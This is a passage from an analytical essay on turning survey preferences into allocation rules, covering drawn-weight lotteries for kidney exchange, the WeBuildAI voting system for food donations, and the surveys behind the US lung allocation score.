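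But each swap also gives the type A patient a kidney, and each uses a different draw to score that transplant. If the type A patient scores 0.4 under the draw for the 70-year-old's pair and 0.8 under the draw for the 30-year-old's pair, the totals are 1.0 and 1.2, and the 30-year-old gets the transplant. The 70-year-old loses because the two random draws score the type A patient differently, even though that patient gets a kidney either way.

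### Fifty runs of the simulated exchange

Freedman ran each of three tie-breaking rules 50 times, with five years of daily matching per run. Each donor had a set of drawn weights that ranked the eight recipient profiles. Freedman measured success by the rank of the recipient's profile under the donor's weights, from 1 (highest) to 8.

| Rule | Median average rank | Patients matched | Effect on profiles |
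|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 4.06 | about 62% | Similar rates for all profiles |
| Single ranking | 3.66 | about 62% | Almost always matches profile 1 |
| Drawn weights | 3.24 | about 62% | Between the other two |

The drawn weights still favour popular profiles, but less strongly than the single ranking does. Freedman concludes that the new rule satisfies the participants' preferences better.

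The ranks are weak evidence for that, because the program chose its transplants by maximising scores from the same draws later used to rank them. The other two rules did not use those draws, and almost any rule would come first on a measure that only it optimises.

A fairer test would judge each transplant by a new draw that wasn't used to choose it, and the single ranking would probably do better. Suppose patients with profiles 3 and 2 compete for one kidney. In the survey, 70 percent of participants chose profile 3. Its average rank across all the survey answers is 2.62, compared with 3.58 for profile 2, and lower is better. Under the single ranking, profile 3 always gets the kidney, so the average rank is 2.62. If a randomly chosen participant decides instead, profile 2 gets the kidney 30 percent of the time. Judged by a second randomly chosen participant, the results would then have an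 average rank of 2.91.

This holds for any two profiles. An independent judge's expected rank for a patient depends only on the average rank of that patient's profile. The single ranking amounts to counting wins, so it orders the profiles by that same average. Drawn weights could do better only in ties that involve several patients at once, or by changing who remains in the pool.

It is also unclear whose satisfaction the ranks measure, because Freedman treats rank as a proxy for individual welfare, but a draw of weights is not an individual. The simulations do show that an exchange can follow different views for different transplants without noticeably reducing the number of people it matches.

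### Should chance decide between views?

The case for drawing weights therefore has to rest on fairness. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, defends lottery voting, a form of randomised dictatorship in which one ballot picked at random decides, so each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. Saunders thinks this is most attractive where a lasting minority knows in advance that it will lose every majority vote. Where majorities change from issue to issue, most people win more often than they lose, and a lottery would just leave fewer people satisfied.

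The main question is therefore whether the kidney participants include such a minority, and the pooled counts can't answer it. A wide fitted distribution would suggest that they do. Even then, kidney exchange is a hard case for the lottery, since Saunders thinks it better suits small stakes, such as friends choosing a restaurant, and situations where no option is terrible.

One objection is that an extreme view can win. Saunders suggests letting courts strike out unjust options, or giving no chance to an option with less than, say, 10 percent support. Freedman's rule has no such minimum, and because a normal distribution has no limits, a draw can occasionally rank a 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer above everyone else, even if no participant holds that view. Freedman regards unusual draws as a way of respecting disagreement, but also recommends finding ways for experts to correct or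 moderate the results.

A lottery over actual respondents would avoid views that nobody holds. It would also be easy to run on this survey because every participant judged all 28 pairs. When two patients compete for one kidney, the exchange could pick a participant at random and follow that person's answer to the same question. In the one pair where the single ranking contradicts the majority, the 30-year-old with two problems would get the kidney 52 percent of the time and the healthy 70-year-old 48 percent.

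Another objection is inconsistency. Two patients with the same profile, blood type and waiting time can get different outcomes because different weights were drawn. Saunders accepts that lottery voting can produce decisions with no common rationale, and considers this a natural drawback of sharing power. The drawback is serious for a public health service, because officials could tell a patient which draw went against them but not why the view it represented should have decided their case.

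When kidneys are scarce, some patients must go without one even though their claims are as strong as those of patients who receive one. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that chance is often the fair way to choose between such patients. They follow the philosopher John Broome, who holds that a person with a slightly weaker claim to a kidney should still have some chance of getting it, in proportion to the strength of the claim. They also worry about people who are rejected again and again. This can happen to low-ranked patients in a kidney exchange, because a fixed ranking puts the same profiles last every day.

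Their argument supports a lottery over patients, which can give very different chances from a lottery over views. Suppose everyone agrees that one patient's claim has a strength of 0.6 and another's 0.5. Broome's lottery gives the second patient a 45 percent chance (0.5/1.1). A lottery over views gives that patient no chance, since the first patient's claim is stronger on every view. A patient's chance under Freedman's rule reflects how much people disagree and is a poor guide to how strong anyone thinks the patient's claim is.

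Philosophers have proposed similar lotteries for one person who is torn between moral theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. A reply to *Sortition Model of Moral Uncertainty* points out a danger in making a new draw for every decision. Someone who is 55 percent sure that a prize is in one envelope, and pays $1 to switch whenever a draw favors the other one, will end up worse off than if they had stuck with either envelope. An exchange is less vulnerable to this problem, because a later draw can't reverse a transplant and the first program protects the daily total.

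### The cost of a lottery, and a fixed alternative

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, measured how much total welfare is lost when a lottery over respondents determines whose weights are used. They fitted weights for each person in a later kidney survey, where respondents compared patients on five attributes, such as expected life years gained and years of waiting. They defined a person's welfare as how much better the decisions are than coin flips, judged by that person's own weights. Total welfare under the lottery was 15.7 percent below the maximum. The loss was 41.8 percent on Moral Machine data, where respondents were more evenly split.

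In theory the loss has no limit. It is worst when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way, because the lottery doesn't account for how strongly people feel. But this measure has the opposite bias from Freedman's. Acting on the average of everyone's weights maximises total welfare, so the lottery could at best tie. Computing the total also requires comparing the sizes of different people's fitted weights, which partly reflect how consistently they answered.

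A lottery over respondents protects against lying, but draws from a fitted normal distribution lack this protection because each respondent's answers shift the whole distribution.

A rule can also share influence without a lottery. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes the angular mean, the direction with the smallest average squared angle to everyone's weights. In the earlier example, a 30 percent minority's weights were 150 degrees from the majority's, and averaging gave the minority 12.5 percent of the contested cases. The angular mean lies 45 degrees from the majority's weights, so the minority wins 45/150, or 30 percent, of those cases. Baharav and colleagues prove that every group agrees with the rule on at least its proportional share of comparisons, provided that the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction.

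Because the weights are fixed, patients with the same profile always get the same score. But the rule can be arbitrary in another way. If 70 percent of people care only about saving the young and 30 percent only about saving the old, the angular mean is 54 degrees from the majority's weights. It gives a weight of 0.59 to youth and 0.81 to something neither group cares about, perhaps drinking. The rule then matches the minority's preference in 30 percent of cases because an irrelevant attribute sometimes outweighs age.

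Baharav and colleagues tested the rule on randomly generated options, using the fitted weights of 404 kidney survey respondents. The angular mean and the ordinary mean were only about one degree apart, and under either mean the respondent who fared worst agreed with the rule's choice in about a third of the comparisons. The results diverged when the researchers kept only the two attributes that divided respondents most. The respondent who fared worst then agreed in fewer than one comparison in a thousand under the ordinary mean and about eight in a thousand under the angular mean.

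## Food donations decided by a vote of fitted models

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, built a system for the Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue that keeps a separate model of each participant's views and holds a vote among the models whenever a donation arrives. The system doesn't need to average the models in advance because a food charity, unlike a car with failed brakes, can wait a few seconds for a decision.

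412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, takes calls from businesses with surplus food, finds a pantry, shelter or similar organisation to receive it, and posts the trip on an app for volunteer drivers. Its dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, and on a busy day each handled more than 100 donations. They often picked organisations they had dealt with recently, and 20 percent of the recipients got 70 percent of the donations. *Automating Food Drop* (2024) reports a similar skew in a programme where one manager matches rejected truckloads of food with food banks. 412 Food Rescue wanted to spread donations more evenly, but sending food to needier places can mean longer drives for volunteers, and its staff were unsure how to balance the two.

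### Two models for each person

The researchers recruited 23 participants: the three employees who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a married couple who took part together as one) and six donors. They described each possible recipient by its travel time from the donor, its number of clients, the weeks since its last donation, its total donations over three months, and the poverty rate, median income and access to fresh food in its clients' neighbourhood. The eighth attribute was whether the donation was a common type, such as bread, or a rarer one, such as meat. The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation, which might have led participants to guess the clients' race, age or gender.

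In the first session, each participant answered 40 to 50 randomly generated pairwise questions. The researchers then fitted one weight per attribute, using the same type of model as Noothigattu and colleagues. In the second session, participants wrote a rule by hand, giving points to each attribute and testing it on a few pairs. Thirteen of them then answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain the fitted model.

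In the third session, participants chose between the two models. A researcher showed them graphs of the models, labelled only X and Y. Participants also reviewed every pair, out of a new set of 50, on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant's own answer. Ten of the fifteen people who reached this session chose the learned model.

For the fourteen participants with complete data, the learned models correctly predicted an average of 83 percent of new answers, and the handwritten rules 78 percent. The learned models had an advantage in this comparison because many participants had retrained theirs after writing the rule. For one participant, the learned model was right only 56 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the handwritten rule.

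Some of the learned models' errors occurred because the models' form was too simple. Several participants preferred medium-sized organisations to both small and large ones, which a single weight for size can't express. Adding squared terms captured this pattern but slightly reduced overall accuracy, probably because there were too few answers to estimate the extra weights. A participant who writes a rule by hand can give medium-sized organisations the most points.

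### What people said about their own models

One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. While writing a rule, they decided that size shouldn't matter, then used the next round of questions to test that principle. A shelter director chose the handwritten rule over the learned model, although the rule predicted 76 percent of the director's answers and the model predicted 90 percent. The director thought policy should come from principles and didn't trust case-by-case answers.

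The two methods produced different priorities for one of the charity's employees. The pairwise questions made the employee think of daily operations, and the learned model gave heavy weight to travel time. The handwritten rule gave heavy weight to income and poverty. The employee called the rule appealing but chose the learned model as closer to what mattered in practice. A survey that used only one of these methods would have missed one of these views.

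Participants also saw the average model for each group. Many volunteers gave recipients' needs as much weight as short drives, although employees had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives. One volunteer lost some trust in the charity after seeing how little its staff weighted poverty and food access, and wondered whether other participants had put enough effort into their models. Most reactions were more positive, and participants generally called the process fair. But they had volunteered to help a charity they already supported, and their interviewers had built the system.

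The kidney respondents and visitors to the Moral Machine had no chance to reject what a model inferred about them. Even in Pittsburgh, eight of the 23 participants, including four of the six donors, dropped out before the third session, but their learned models still vote.

### A vote of three models

When a donation arrives, each person's model scores every eligible recipient and ranks them. The system combines the rankings by Borda count, which gives a recipient one point for every other recipient ranked below it. It runs a new count for each donation, whereas the kidney ranking came from a single count of pooled answers.

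Suppose a donation could go to a pantry (10 minutes away, in an area with 10 percent poverty), a school club (20 minutes, 30 percent) or a shelter (40 minutes, 50 percent). Three models use only these two attributes:

| Model | Weight per 10 minutes | Weight per 10 points of poverty | Pantry | School club | Shelter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity employee | −3 | +1 | −2 (2 points) | −3 (1 point) | −7 (0 points) |
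| Recipient's employee | −1 | +2 | 1 (0 points) | 4 (1 point) | 6 (2 points) |
| Volunteer | −1 | +0.7 | −0.3 (1 point) | 0.1 (2 points) | −0.5 (0 points) |
| Total points | | | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The school club wins. If the models had named only their first choices, the result would have been a three-way tie.

In the Pittsburgh system, some models have more votes than others. All but one of the participants the researchers asked thought influence should depend on a person's role. On average, they gave 46 percent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 percent to recipients, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. If each of the three models in the example gets its group's share of the votes, the pantry wins with 111 points (2 × 46 + 19), ahead of the school club with 108 and the shelter with 48.

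The members of a group share its votes equally, so each of the three employees has about eight times as much influence as each of the six donors. People from recipient organisations help decide who gets the food and also compete for it. Lee and colleagues think strategic answers would bring little benefit, since the same model votes on many unpredictable donations. That seems right for a single donation, but a large pantry would gain in the long run from any model that favours larger organisations.

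### Why Borda count tolerates prediction errors

Since the models sometimes mispredict what people want, Kahng and colleagues asked which voting rules would usually give the same result with predicted rankings as with true ones. They assume that each voter has a true ranking and that the prediction is a random distortion of it, following the Mallows model:

$$P(\text{predicted ranking}) \propto \varphi^{\,d}$$

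Here $d$ is the number of pairs that the predicted ranking puts in the wrong order, and $\varphi$, which lies between 0 and 1, is higher when predictions are worse. Most errors involve options close together in the voter's ranking. With $\varphi = 0.5$, the prediction swaps two neighbours a third of the time, options four places apart about 11 percent of the time, and options nine places apart less than 1 percent of the time.

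A Borda score depends on an option's position in every ranking, and large errors in position are rare. With $\varphi = 0.5$, the chance that a prediction puts an option ten or more places too high is at most one in 500. Many voters' predictions would have to be badly wrong in the same direction to overturn a big lead. Kahng and colleagues prove that if one option's average score is far enough above another's, the probability that prediction errors reverse them shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. The lead has to be large however many voters there are, because some errors don't cancel out. An option at the top of a ranking, for example, can only move down.

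They also prove that rules based on pairwise majorities lack this protection. Suppose there are ten recipients, and 60 percent of voters rank X first and Y second, while the other 40 percent rank Y first and X last. With $\varphi = 0.5$, the predictions swap X and Y for a third of the first group but for almost nobody in the second, so X's predicted support against Y falls from 60 percent to about 40 percent. A rule that follows the predicted majority then wrongly puts Y ahead of X, and adding more voters makes this mistake more likely.

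Borda count avoids this mistake only because it already ranks Y above X on the true rankings, with an average of 8.4 points per voter for Y and 5.4 for X. The theorem compares each rule's result with the result the same rule would have produced without errors. It gives no reason to think Borda's choice is right, and people who believe the majority should decide would object to Y with or without the errors.

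The proof also makes strong assumptions. It assumes that each voter has one true ranking to predict, but the employee with two sets of priorities may not have had one. It treats errors as independent between voters, but models of the same form can share a fault. If many people favour medium-sized organisations and none of their models can express that preference, every model will misplace the same recipients, and adding voters won't help. Kahng and colleagues put the accuracy of the food models at about 90 percent and assume the same level of error for every voter, but the learned models that Lee and colleagues tested ranged in accuracy from 56 to 94 percent.

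In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, errors rarely reversed the order of two options unless their true scores were close. The Pittsburgh vote has only 23 models, and the employees' large share of the votes concentrates voting power in even fewer. By a standard measure (the square of the total votes, divided by the sum of each model's squared votes), it is equivalent to a vote among about 12 equal participants.

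### Results on past donations

Lee and colleagues ran the vote on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018, with 380 eligible recipients, and compared its choices with the dispatchers'.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Vote of fitted models |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the less-served half | about 5% | about 20% |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
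| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The vote spread food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas, without longer drives. Choosing recipients at random spread food even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, but it didn't favour poorer areas.

The models had an easier task than a real dispatcher. The simulation excluded organisations that were closed or didn't take that type of food, but every remaining recipient accepted whatever it was offered, whereas a dispatcher has to find one that answers the phone and agrees. Lee and colleagues also didn't run a simpler rule, such as averaged weights, on the same donations, so the improvement may come from scoring recipients consistently on sensible attributes, with the vote itself adding little.

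### From a vote to a ranked list

The researchers built the vote into the charity's software to help dispatchers. The software listed the top twelve recipients, with each one's Borda score, its average rank in each group and the attributes on which it stood out. A dispatcher made the final choice, as almost all participants wanted. One employee said a computer would never know which organisation loves peaches and bakes peach pies.

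Lee and colleagues planned a field trial next, but *Social Choice and AI* (Procaccia, 2026), a lecture by one of the system's designers, still presents only the results on past donations. A related tool, Suggested Nonprofits, became widely available in 2024 as part of the software that 412 Food Rescue and other charities use. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* traces it to research with Lee. The tool removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then ranks the rest by factors such as distance and time since their last donation. It doesn't yet use local data on food insecurity, because coverage is patchy. Food Rescue Hero's description mentions no models of individual people and no vote, so the charities seem to have kept the ranked list and some of the attributes but dropped the vote.

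According to Ridge, in *People Over Algorithms*, organisations in the bottom quarter for donations before the launch have received twice as many since. Some would probably have risen anyway, since a few bad months can put an organisation in the bottom quarter. Even if the tool caused the whole increase, that would not be evidence for voting.

### Rankings without strengths, reasons or clients

The vote, unlike an average, keeps each person's full ranking separate until the decision. The dispatcher can therefore see which groups disagree, and the charity can replace one person's model or change a group's share of the votes without refitting the other models.

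The count ignores the distances between scores. If the weights for the recipient's employee in the example were three times as large, that model's ranking would be the same and the school club would still win the equal vote, but averaging the three sets of weights would now select the shelter. Ignoring the size of the weights has an advantage, because large fitted weights may only mean that someone answered consistently. The disadvantage is that a person who cares intensely about poverty has no more influence than one who barely cares.

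*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) gives a limit on how much total benefit a Borda vote can lose when there are very many voters. Suppose each option's benefit to a person ranges from 0 to 1, and people facing the largest possible difference choose the better option 95 percent of the time. The Borda winner then provides at least about 30 percent of the highest possible total benefit. If people choose the better option 99.9 percent of the time, the guarantee falls to about 14 percent, because near-certain choices reveal less about how much people care.

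A ranking also leaves out people's reasons and any option that isn't on the list. In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) studied San Francisco's school assignment system, in which families rank the existing schools. A council of African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, and no ranking could express that. In Pittsburgh, a pantry worker could say which organisation should get a carload of bread, but not that the charity should look for donors closer to poor areas. Robertson and Salehi think combining preferences can build trust where people have fairly equal power and resources, and they recommend public discussion alongside it.

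The vote included no models of the people who eat the food. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for them and most knew little about how donations reached them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. The participants were nearly all white, and full participation took four or five sessions over a year. Garg (2025) argues in *Heterogeneous participation and allocation skews* that systems that rely on people's input tend to favour those who are already better off, because they can more easily spare the time. Lee and colleagues planned to recruit clients and more people from minority groups for the next version.

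## Pairwise surveys behind the US lung allocation score

Pairwise comparisons have also helped set an official rule. Since March 2023, the OPTN has used a composite score to decide which patient gets the first offer of each lung from a dead donor. An OPTN committee chose the score's weights after a survey in which people compared the goals of lung allocation two at a time. The committee considered the answers alongside simulations and federal law, rather than having a program convert them into the rule.

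### From classes to a single score

The previous rule sorted patients into 36 classes, using criteria such as blood type and distance from the donor hospital, and ranked them only within each class. In an example from Miller and Alcorn (2021), *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, a briefing for the OPTN's Board of Directors, a patient 249 nautical miles away with the donor's exact blood type came before one 251 nautical miles away with a compatible type, even if the second patient was much closer to death.

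The new system, which the OPTN calls continuous distribution, adds up points instead:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k W_k R_k$$

$R_k$ is the patient's rating on attribute $k$, from 0 to 1. The weight $W_k$ is the most points that attribute can contribute, and the weights add up to 100.

Analysts estimated the old rule's weights by fitting a points system to records of past matches. Distance received 81 percent of the weight, but Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, warns that this figure comes from comparing a patient at the donor hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Over less extreme distances, the weight would be far lower, though still higher than for any other factor. A weight therefore means little unless we know the range of the attribute.

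### The analytic hierarchy process

The survey used the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty published in 1980. Respondents compare two goals at a time, rather than two patients, and say which goal matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). The method treats each answer as a ratio, so a 5 means that one goal counts five times as much as the other.

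Suppose a respondent considers urgency (the risk of dying on the waiting list) and survival after the transplant equally important. The respondent also rates urgency 5 times as important as proximity to the donor, and survival 3 times as important as proximity. In the comparison matrix, each entry states how many times as important the row's goal is as the column's, with the goals in the order urgency, survival, proximity:

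$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 5 \\ 1 & 1 & 3 \\ 1/5 & 1/3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, so multiplying them by the matrix changes their size but not their proportions. With three goals, they can also be found by multiplying the entries in each row, taking the cube root of each product, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The products are 5, 3 and 1/15, the cube roots are 1.71, 1.44 and 0.41, and the weights are 0.48, 0.41 and 0.11.

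These answers are slightly inconsistent. If urgency equals survival and survival is 3 times proximity, urgency should be 3 times proximity too, but the respondent said 5. The weights are a compromise that makes urgency 4.2 times as important as proximity and survival 3.6 times. To measure the inconsistency, the analyst takes $\lambda$, the factor by which the matrix multiplies the weights. It equals the number of goals, $n$, if the answers agree perfectly, and is higher if they don't. In this example it is about 3.03:

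$$\frac{\lambda - n}{n - 1} = \frac{3.029 - 3}{2} \approx 0.015$$

Dividing this by 0.58, the average for three-goal matrices filled in at random, gives a consistency ratio of about 0.025. The usual limit is 0.10, above which the respondent should reconsider the answers.

"Hierarchy" in the method's name refers to goals and sub-goals, not to people within groups as in a hierarchical model. In the lung survey, for example, the sub-goals of placement efficiency are reducing travel costs and avoiding other drawbacks of distance, such as delays.

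This method takes the distances between weights from respondents' ratings, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit takes them from an assumed curve. But respondents compare abstract criteria, such as urgency against proximity, without being told whether the patients' life expectancies differ by a day or a year, or whether the lungs must travel 50 miles or 5,000. Two people who give the same rating may therefore have different trade-offs in mind.

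The scale also has no zero. Several respondents objected to any priority for people who had once donated an organ, but the most they could do was rate each of the other five goals 9 times as important. If they rated those five as equal to each other, past donation would still get 1/46 of the weight, or about 2 percent.

### 196 respondents, eight minutes each

The OPTN ran the survey in the summer of 2020 and publicised it on its website, at regional meetings and through professional and patient organisations. Of the 196 respondents, 44 percent were transplant hospital professionals and 31 percent were patients, a category that included recipients' families. Alcorn reminds the committee that this was not a public opinion survey. Respondents compared all 15 pairs of six goals, and also compared the two sub-goals of placement efficiency with each other. They took eight minutes on average, or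 about 30 seconds per comparison.

A plain average of the answers leans towards the views of hospital professionals, the largest group, so Alcorn also gives results in which six groups count equally. But this gives two-thirds of the weight to four small groups that together make up a quarter of the respondents. On average, each of their members counts about seven times as much as a hospital professional. One of these groups, the staff of organisations that recover organs from donors, ranked priority for past living donors first, while every other group ranked it last or second to last.

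Averaging also hides disagreement. When patients and hospital professionals compared urgency with survival, some gave extreme ratings in each direction, but each group's average favored one goal or the other only moderately. Analysts usually combine such ratings with the geometric mean. If one person rates urgency 9 times as important as survival and another says the reverse, the geometric mean is 1, a rating of equal importance that neither person gave.

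### How far the weights followed the answers

| Goal | Old rule, as inferred | Survey, groups counted equally | Committee's own answers | Adopted in 2021 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 18% | 27% | 25% | 23.61% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 10% | 25% | 23.61% |
| Hard-to-match patients | 5% | 18% | 10% (probably 19%) | 15% | 14.17% |
| Patients under 18 | 4% | 22% | 26% | 20% | 18.89% |
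| Past living donors | none | 11% | 9% | 5% | 4.72% |
| Placement efficiency | 81% | 10% | 9% | 10% | 15% |

Committee members took the survey too, but the weights Alcorn prints for them add up to only 91 percent. Alcorn also reports that they gave 46 percent to utility and 54 percent to equity. The weights for the utility goals (urgency, survival and efficiency) add up to exactly 46, so the missing 9 points must belong to one or more of the equity goals. Adding all 9 to the weight for hard-to-match patients is the simplest correction that keeps the goals in their printed order.

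The adopted weights are much closer to the survey's than to the old rule's. Turning the survey's weights into the adopted ones means moving about 12 points out of 100, while starting from the old rule's weights means moving 71. This doesn't prove that the survey influenced the committee. Its members gave efficiency only 9 percent in their own answers, so they would probably have reduced the role of distance anyway. The best evidence of influence is the weight for survival after a transplant. Committee members rated it far below urgency, but respondents rated the two about equally, and the committee adopted equal weights.

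Simulations also supported that choice. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses US transplant data, compared six sets of weights with the old rule. Equal weights reduced simulated deaths on the waiting list from 435 to 260, while the share of recipients who died within two years stayed at about 23.4 percent. Counting urgency twice as much as survival reduced waiting-list deaths to 231 but raised two-year deaths among recipients to 23.7 percent. The committee chose equal weights because they gave the highest combined survival.

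Researchers at MIT tested other weights and found that children's transplant rates hardly improved once the weight for being under 18 passed 20 percent. They also warned that giving blood type a weight above 10 percent could leave patients with types A and AB worse off than those with types O and B.

The committee departed furthest from the survey, in relative terms, on past living donors. Miller and Alcorn write that respondents favoured a weight of about 12 percent, but the committee chose 5 percent, partly because a higher weight would leave less for other goals and partly because living donors very rarely need a lung. Neither reason is convincing, because if the other weights all shrink in proportion, patients who have never donated stay in the same order, and the extra points matter only when a past donor is on the list. A better argument for the lower weight is that 12 points is more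 than the difference in urgency points between a patient likely to live 100 days without a transplant and one likely to live the whole year.

The Board also received a confused account of the survey, with weights that added up to about 132 percent. According to Miller and Alcorn, respondents wanted about 25 percent of the score each for urgency and survival, about 40 percent for hard-to-match patients, 20 percent for children, 12 percent for past donors and 10 percent for efficiency.

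### The curves that respondents never rated

The committee also had to choose the curves that turn a patient's condition into points, which the survey didn't cover. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the formulas. For urgency, with $d$ as the number of days a patient can expect to live over the next year without a transplant, the formula is

$$R = \frac{25^{\,1 - d/365} - 1}{24}$$

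With a weight of 25, a patient expected to live 30 days without a transplant gets 18.9 points, and one expected to live half a year gets 4.2. A straight line would give them 22.9 and 12.5. The committee reasoned that when a day passes, a patient with four days left loses a quarter of their remaining chance of a transplant, while a patient with 100 days left loses only 1 percent. For survival after a transplant, it used a straight line because each extra day of life counts the same.

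A curve can remove most of a weight's effect. On the height curve, a patient too tall or too short for half of all donors gets less than half a point out of 5. Miller and Alcorn also describe a steep curve for blood type. Type O patients can take lungs only from type O donors, roughly half of all donors, so a similar curve would have given them only a small part of the available points.

The OPTN corrected the blood-type points in September 2023, about six months after the score took effect, to improve access for type O patients. After the change, type O patients received all 5 points, while type B received 2.24, type A 0.30 and type AB none. The weight for blood type stayed at 5 percent.

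### Effects and a disputed correction

*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a 2026 review, reports that access appears to have improved for short patients, women and some patients whose immune systems reject many donors' organs. Patients with type O blood and those who are hardest to match still face disadvantages, and lungs travel further. Allocation out of sequence, in which organisations offer organs outside the order of the official list, has also increased. This makes the score harder to judge, since a group's poor results may come from the score's weights or from departures from the list.

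In October 2025, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, documented that the rise had coincided with the new lung score. The Board asked the lung committee for changes to simplify logistics. According to the minutes of the Board's November meeting (OPTN, 2025), out-of-sequence allocation was already falling towards its earlier level, and committee members were unanimously uncomfortable about changing the score at that point. They voted 9 to 0, with 3 abstentions, to raise the weight on placement efficiency from 10 to 15 percent and adopt a new distance curve, which they considered the most responsible option if the Board insisted on acting. The Board approved these changes as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2.

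The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other patient groups complained that the Board had apparently overridden the committee's unanimous advice, and asked when the public could comment. They left out the conditional vote, but that vote wasn't an endorsement of the change.

The new weights took effect on 7 May 2026. Because the OPTN reduced all the other weights in proportion, patients at the same distance from a donor keep the same order. Under the old formulas, a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor hospital scored 2.8 points less than an otherwise identical patient at the hospital. Now the difference is 11.25 points, four times as large. The new curve contributes more to this increase than the new weight for efficiency, which rose by only half.

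The committee's modelling suggested that this version would avoid most of the harm to children and type O patients, but that short patients would remain vulnerable. The Lung Transplant Foundation later reported that the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation had criticised both the evidence for the change and the use of emergency powers. The measure remains in effect during the OPTN's formal policy process, but expires after twelve months unless the Board adopts or replaces it after public comment.

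### The paused plan for kidneys

The OPTN had planned a similar score for kidneys from deceased donors, separate from the experimental ranking for kidney exchange. It surveyed the transplant community about the goals in the winter of 2022, and *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) was still presenting the plan for public comment in January 2025.

That July, HRSA paused all new policy work on continuous distribution. HRSA's *Modernization in Action* explains that the OPTN needed to deal with out-of-sequence allocation first. The kidney committee's minutes from that month (OPTN, 2025) record that the pause would last "until further notice" and that one member thought the two projects could continue together. Its minutes of 24 November 2025 still describe the kidney plan as paused. It is unclear whether work resumed in 2026.

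### What a committee adds, and what the survey loses

A committee can respond to reasons as well as ratings. The survey asked about survival for at least one year after a transplant, and several respondents objected that this was too short. The committee switched to five-year survival, whereas a fitted rule would have kept the one-year measure. But the committee kept the original ratings, even though respondents hadn't rated five-year survival and one had commented, "My vote would be different for longer-term outcomes."

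A committee can also apply legal limits. Federal rules require lung allocation to take account of medical urgency, avoid futile transplants and promote access, whatever respondents prefer. The OPTN considered whether giving points to past donors would violate the ban on paying for organs. If the score is wrong for a particular patient, a review board of doctors can award more points for any goal except placement efficiency.

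The main objection is that the survey is then only advisory. According to committee minutes from October 2020 (OPTN, 2020), the results "can help inform" the weights, which doesn't oblige the committee to follow them. It can cite respondents where it agrees with them and give other reasons where it doesn't. Anyone with the data can calculate how different answers would have changed the weights in a fitted rule, but nobody can do this when a committee sets them.

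Making the answers binding would be hard to defend, since 196 people who chose to take part would control access to lungs for the whole country after about eight minutes' thought each. A committee could instead treat the survey's weights as a default and publish a reason for every departure. Miller and Alcorn (2021) come fairly close to this, despite the errors in their figures. The American Society of Transplantation raised the concern that it wasn't clear how the OPTN would change weights later (AST, 2021). When the Board raised placement efficiency to 15 percent, the OPTN justified the change by citing shorter travel and better compliance, without mentioning in its policy paper that survey respondents had favoured 10 percent.

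## Repeated questions, undecided answers and interviews about kidney choices

The weights in a decision rule fitted to a survey should reflect views that last, so it matters whether people would give the same answers a week later.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this with kidney choices. They invited people to ten online sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six pairs that appeared in every session, in a shuffled layout that made them harder to recognise. The researchers analysed the answers of everyone who completed at least half of the 600 questions. In one study, 19 people saw four attributes per patient, and in the other, 52 people saw five. In the five-attribute study, each repeated pair appeared twice per session, so a participant could judge it up to 20 times.

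Stability here means the share of a person's answers that favored the patient they chose more often. The table shows one of the three clear pairs in the five-attribute study and all three contested pairs. Each profile lists years of life gained, elderly dependents, years of waiting, weekly working hours after the transplant, and weight.

| Patient A | Patient B | Chose A | Average stability |
|---|---|---|---|
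| 20 years, 2 dependents, 5 waiting, 30 hours, normal | 5 years, none, 3 waiting, 40 hours, overweight | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| 25 years, 2 dependents, 5 waiting, 10 hours, normal | 20 years, 1 dependent, 7 waiting, 30 hours, overweight | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| 10 years, 1 dependent, 5 waiting, 20 hours, underweight | 20 years, none, 3 waiting, 40 hours, obese | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| 5 years, none, 7 waiting, 20 hours, normal | 10 years, 2 dependents, 3 waiting, 30 hours, obese | 71.9% | 87.9% |

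Answers to the other clear pairs were also more than 99 percent stable. In the four-attribute study, answers were about 99 percent stable for clear pairs and 90 to 95 percent stable for the pairs the researchers had expected to divide people.

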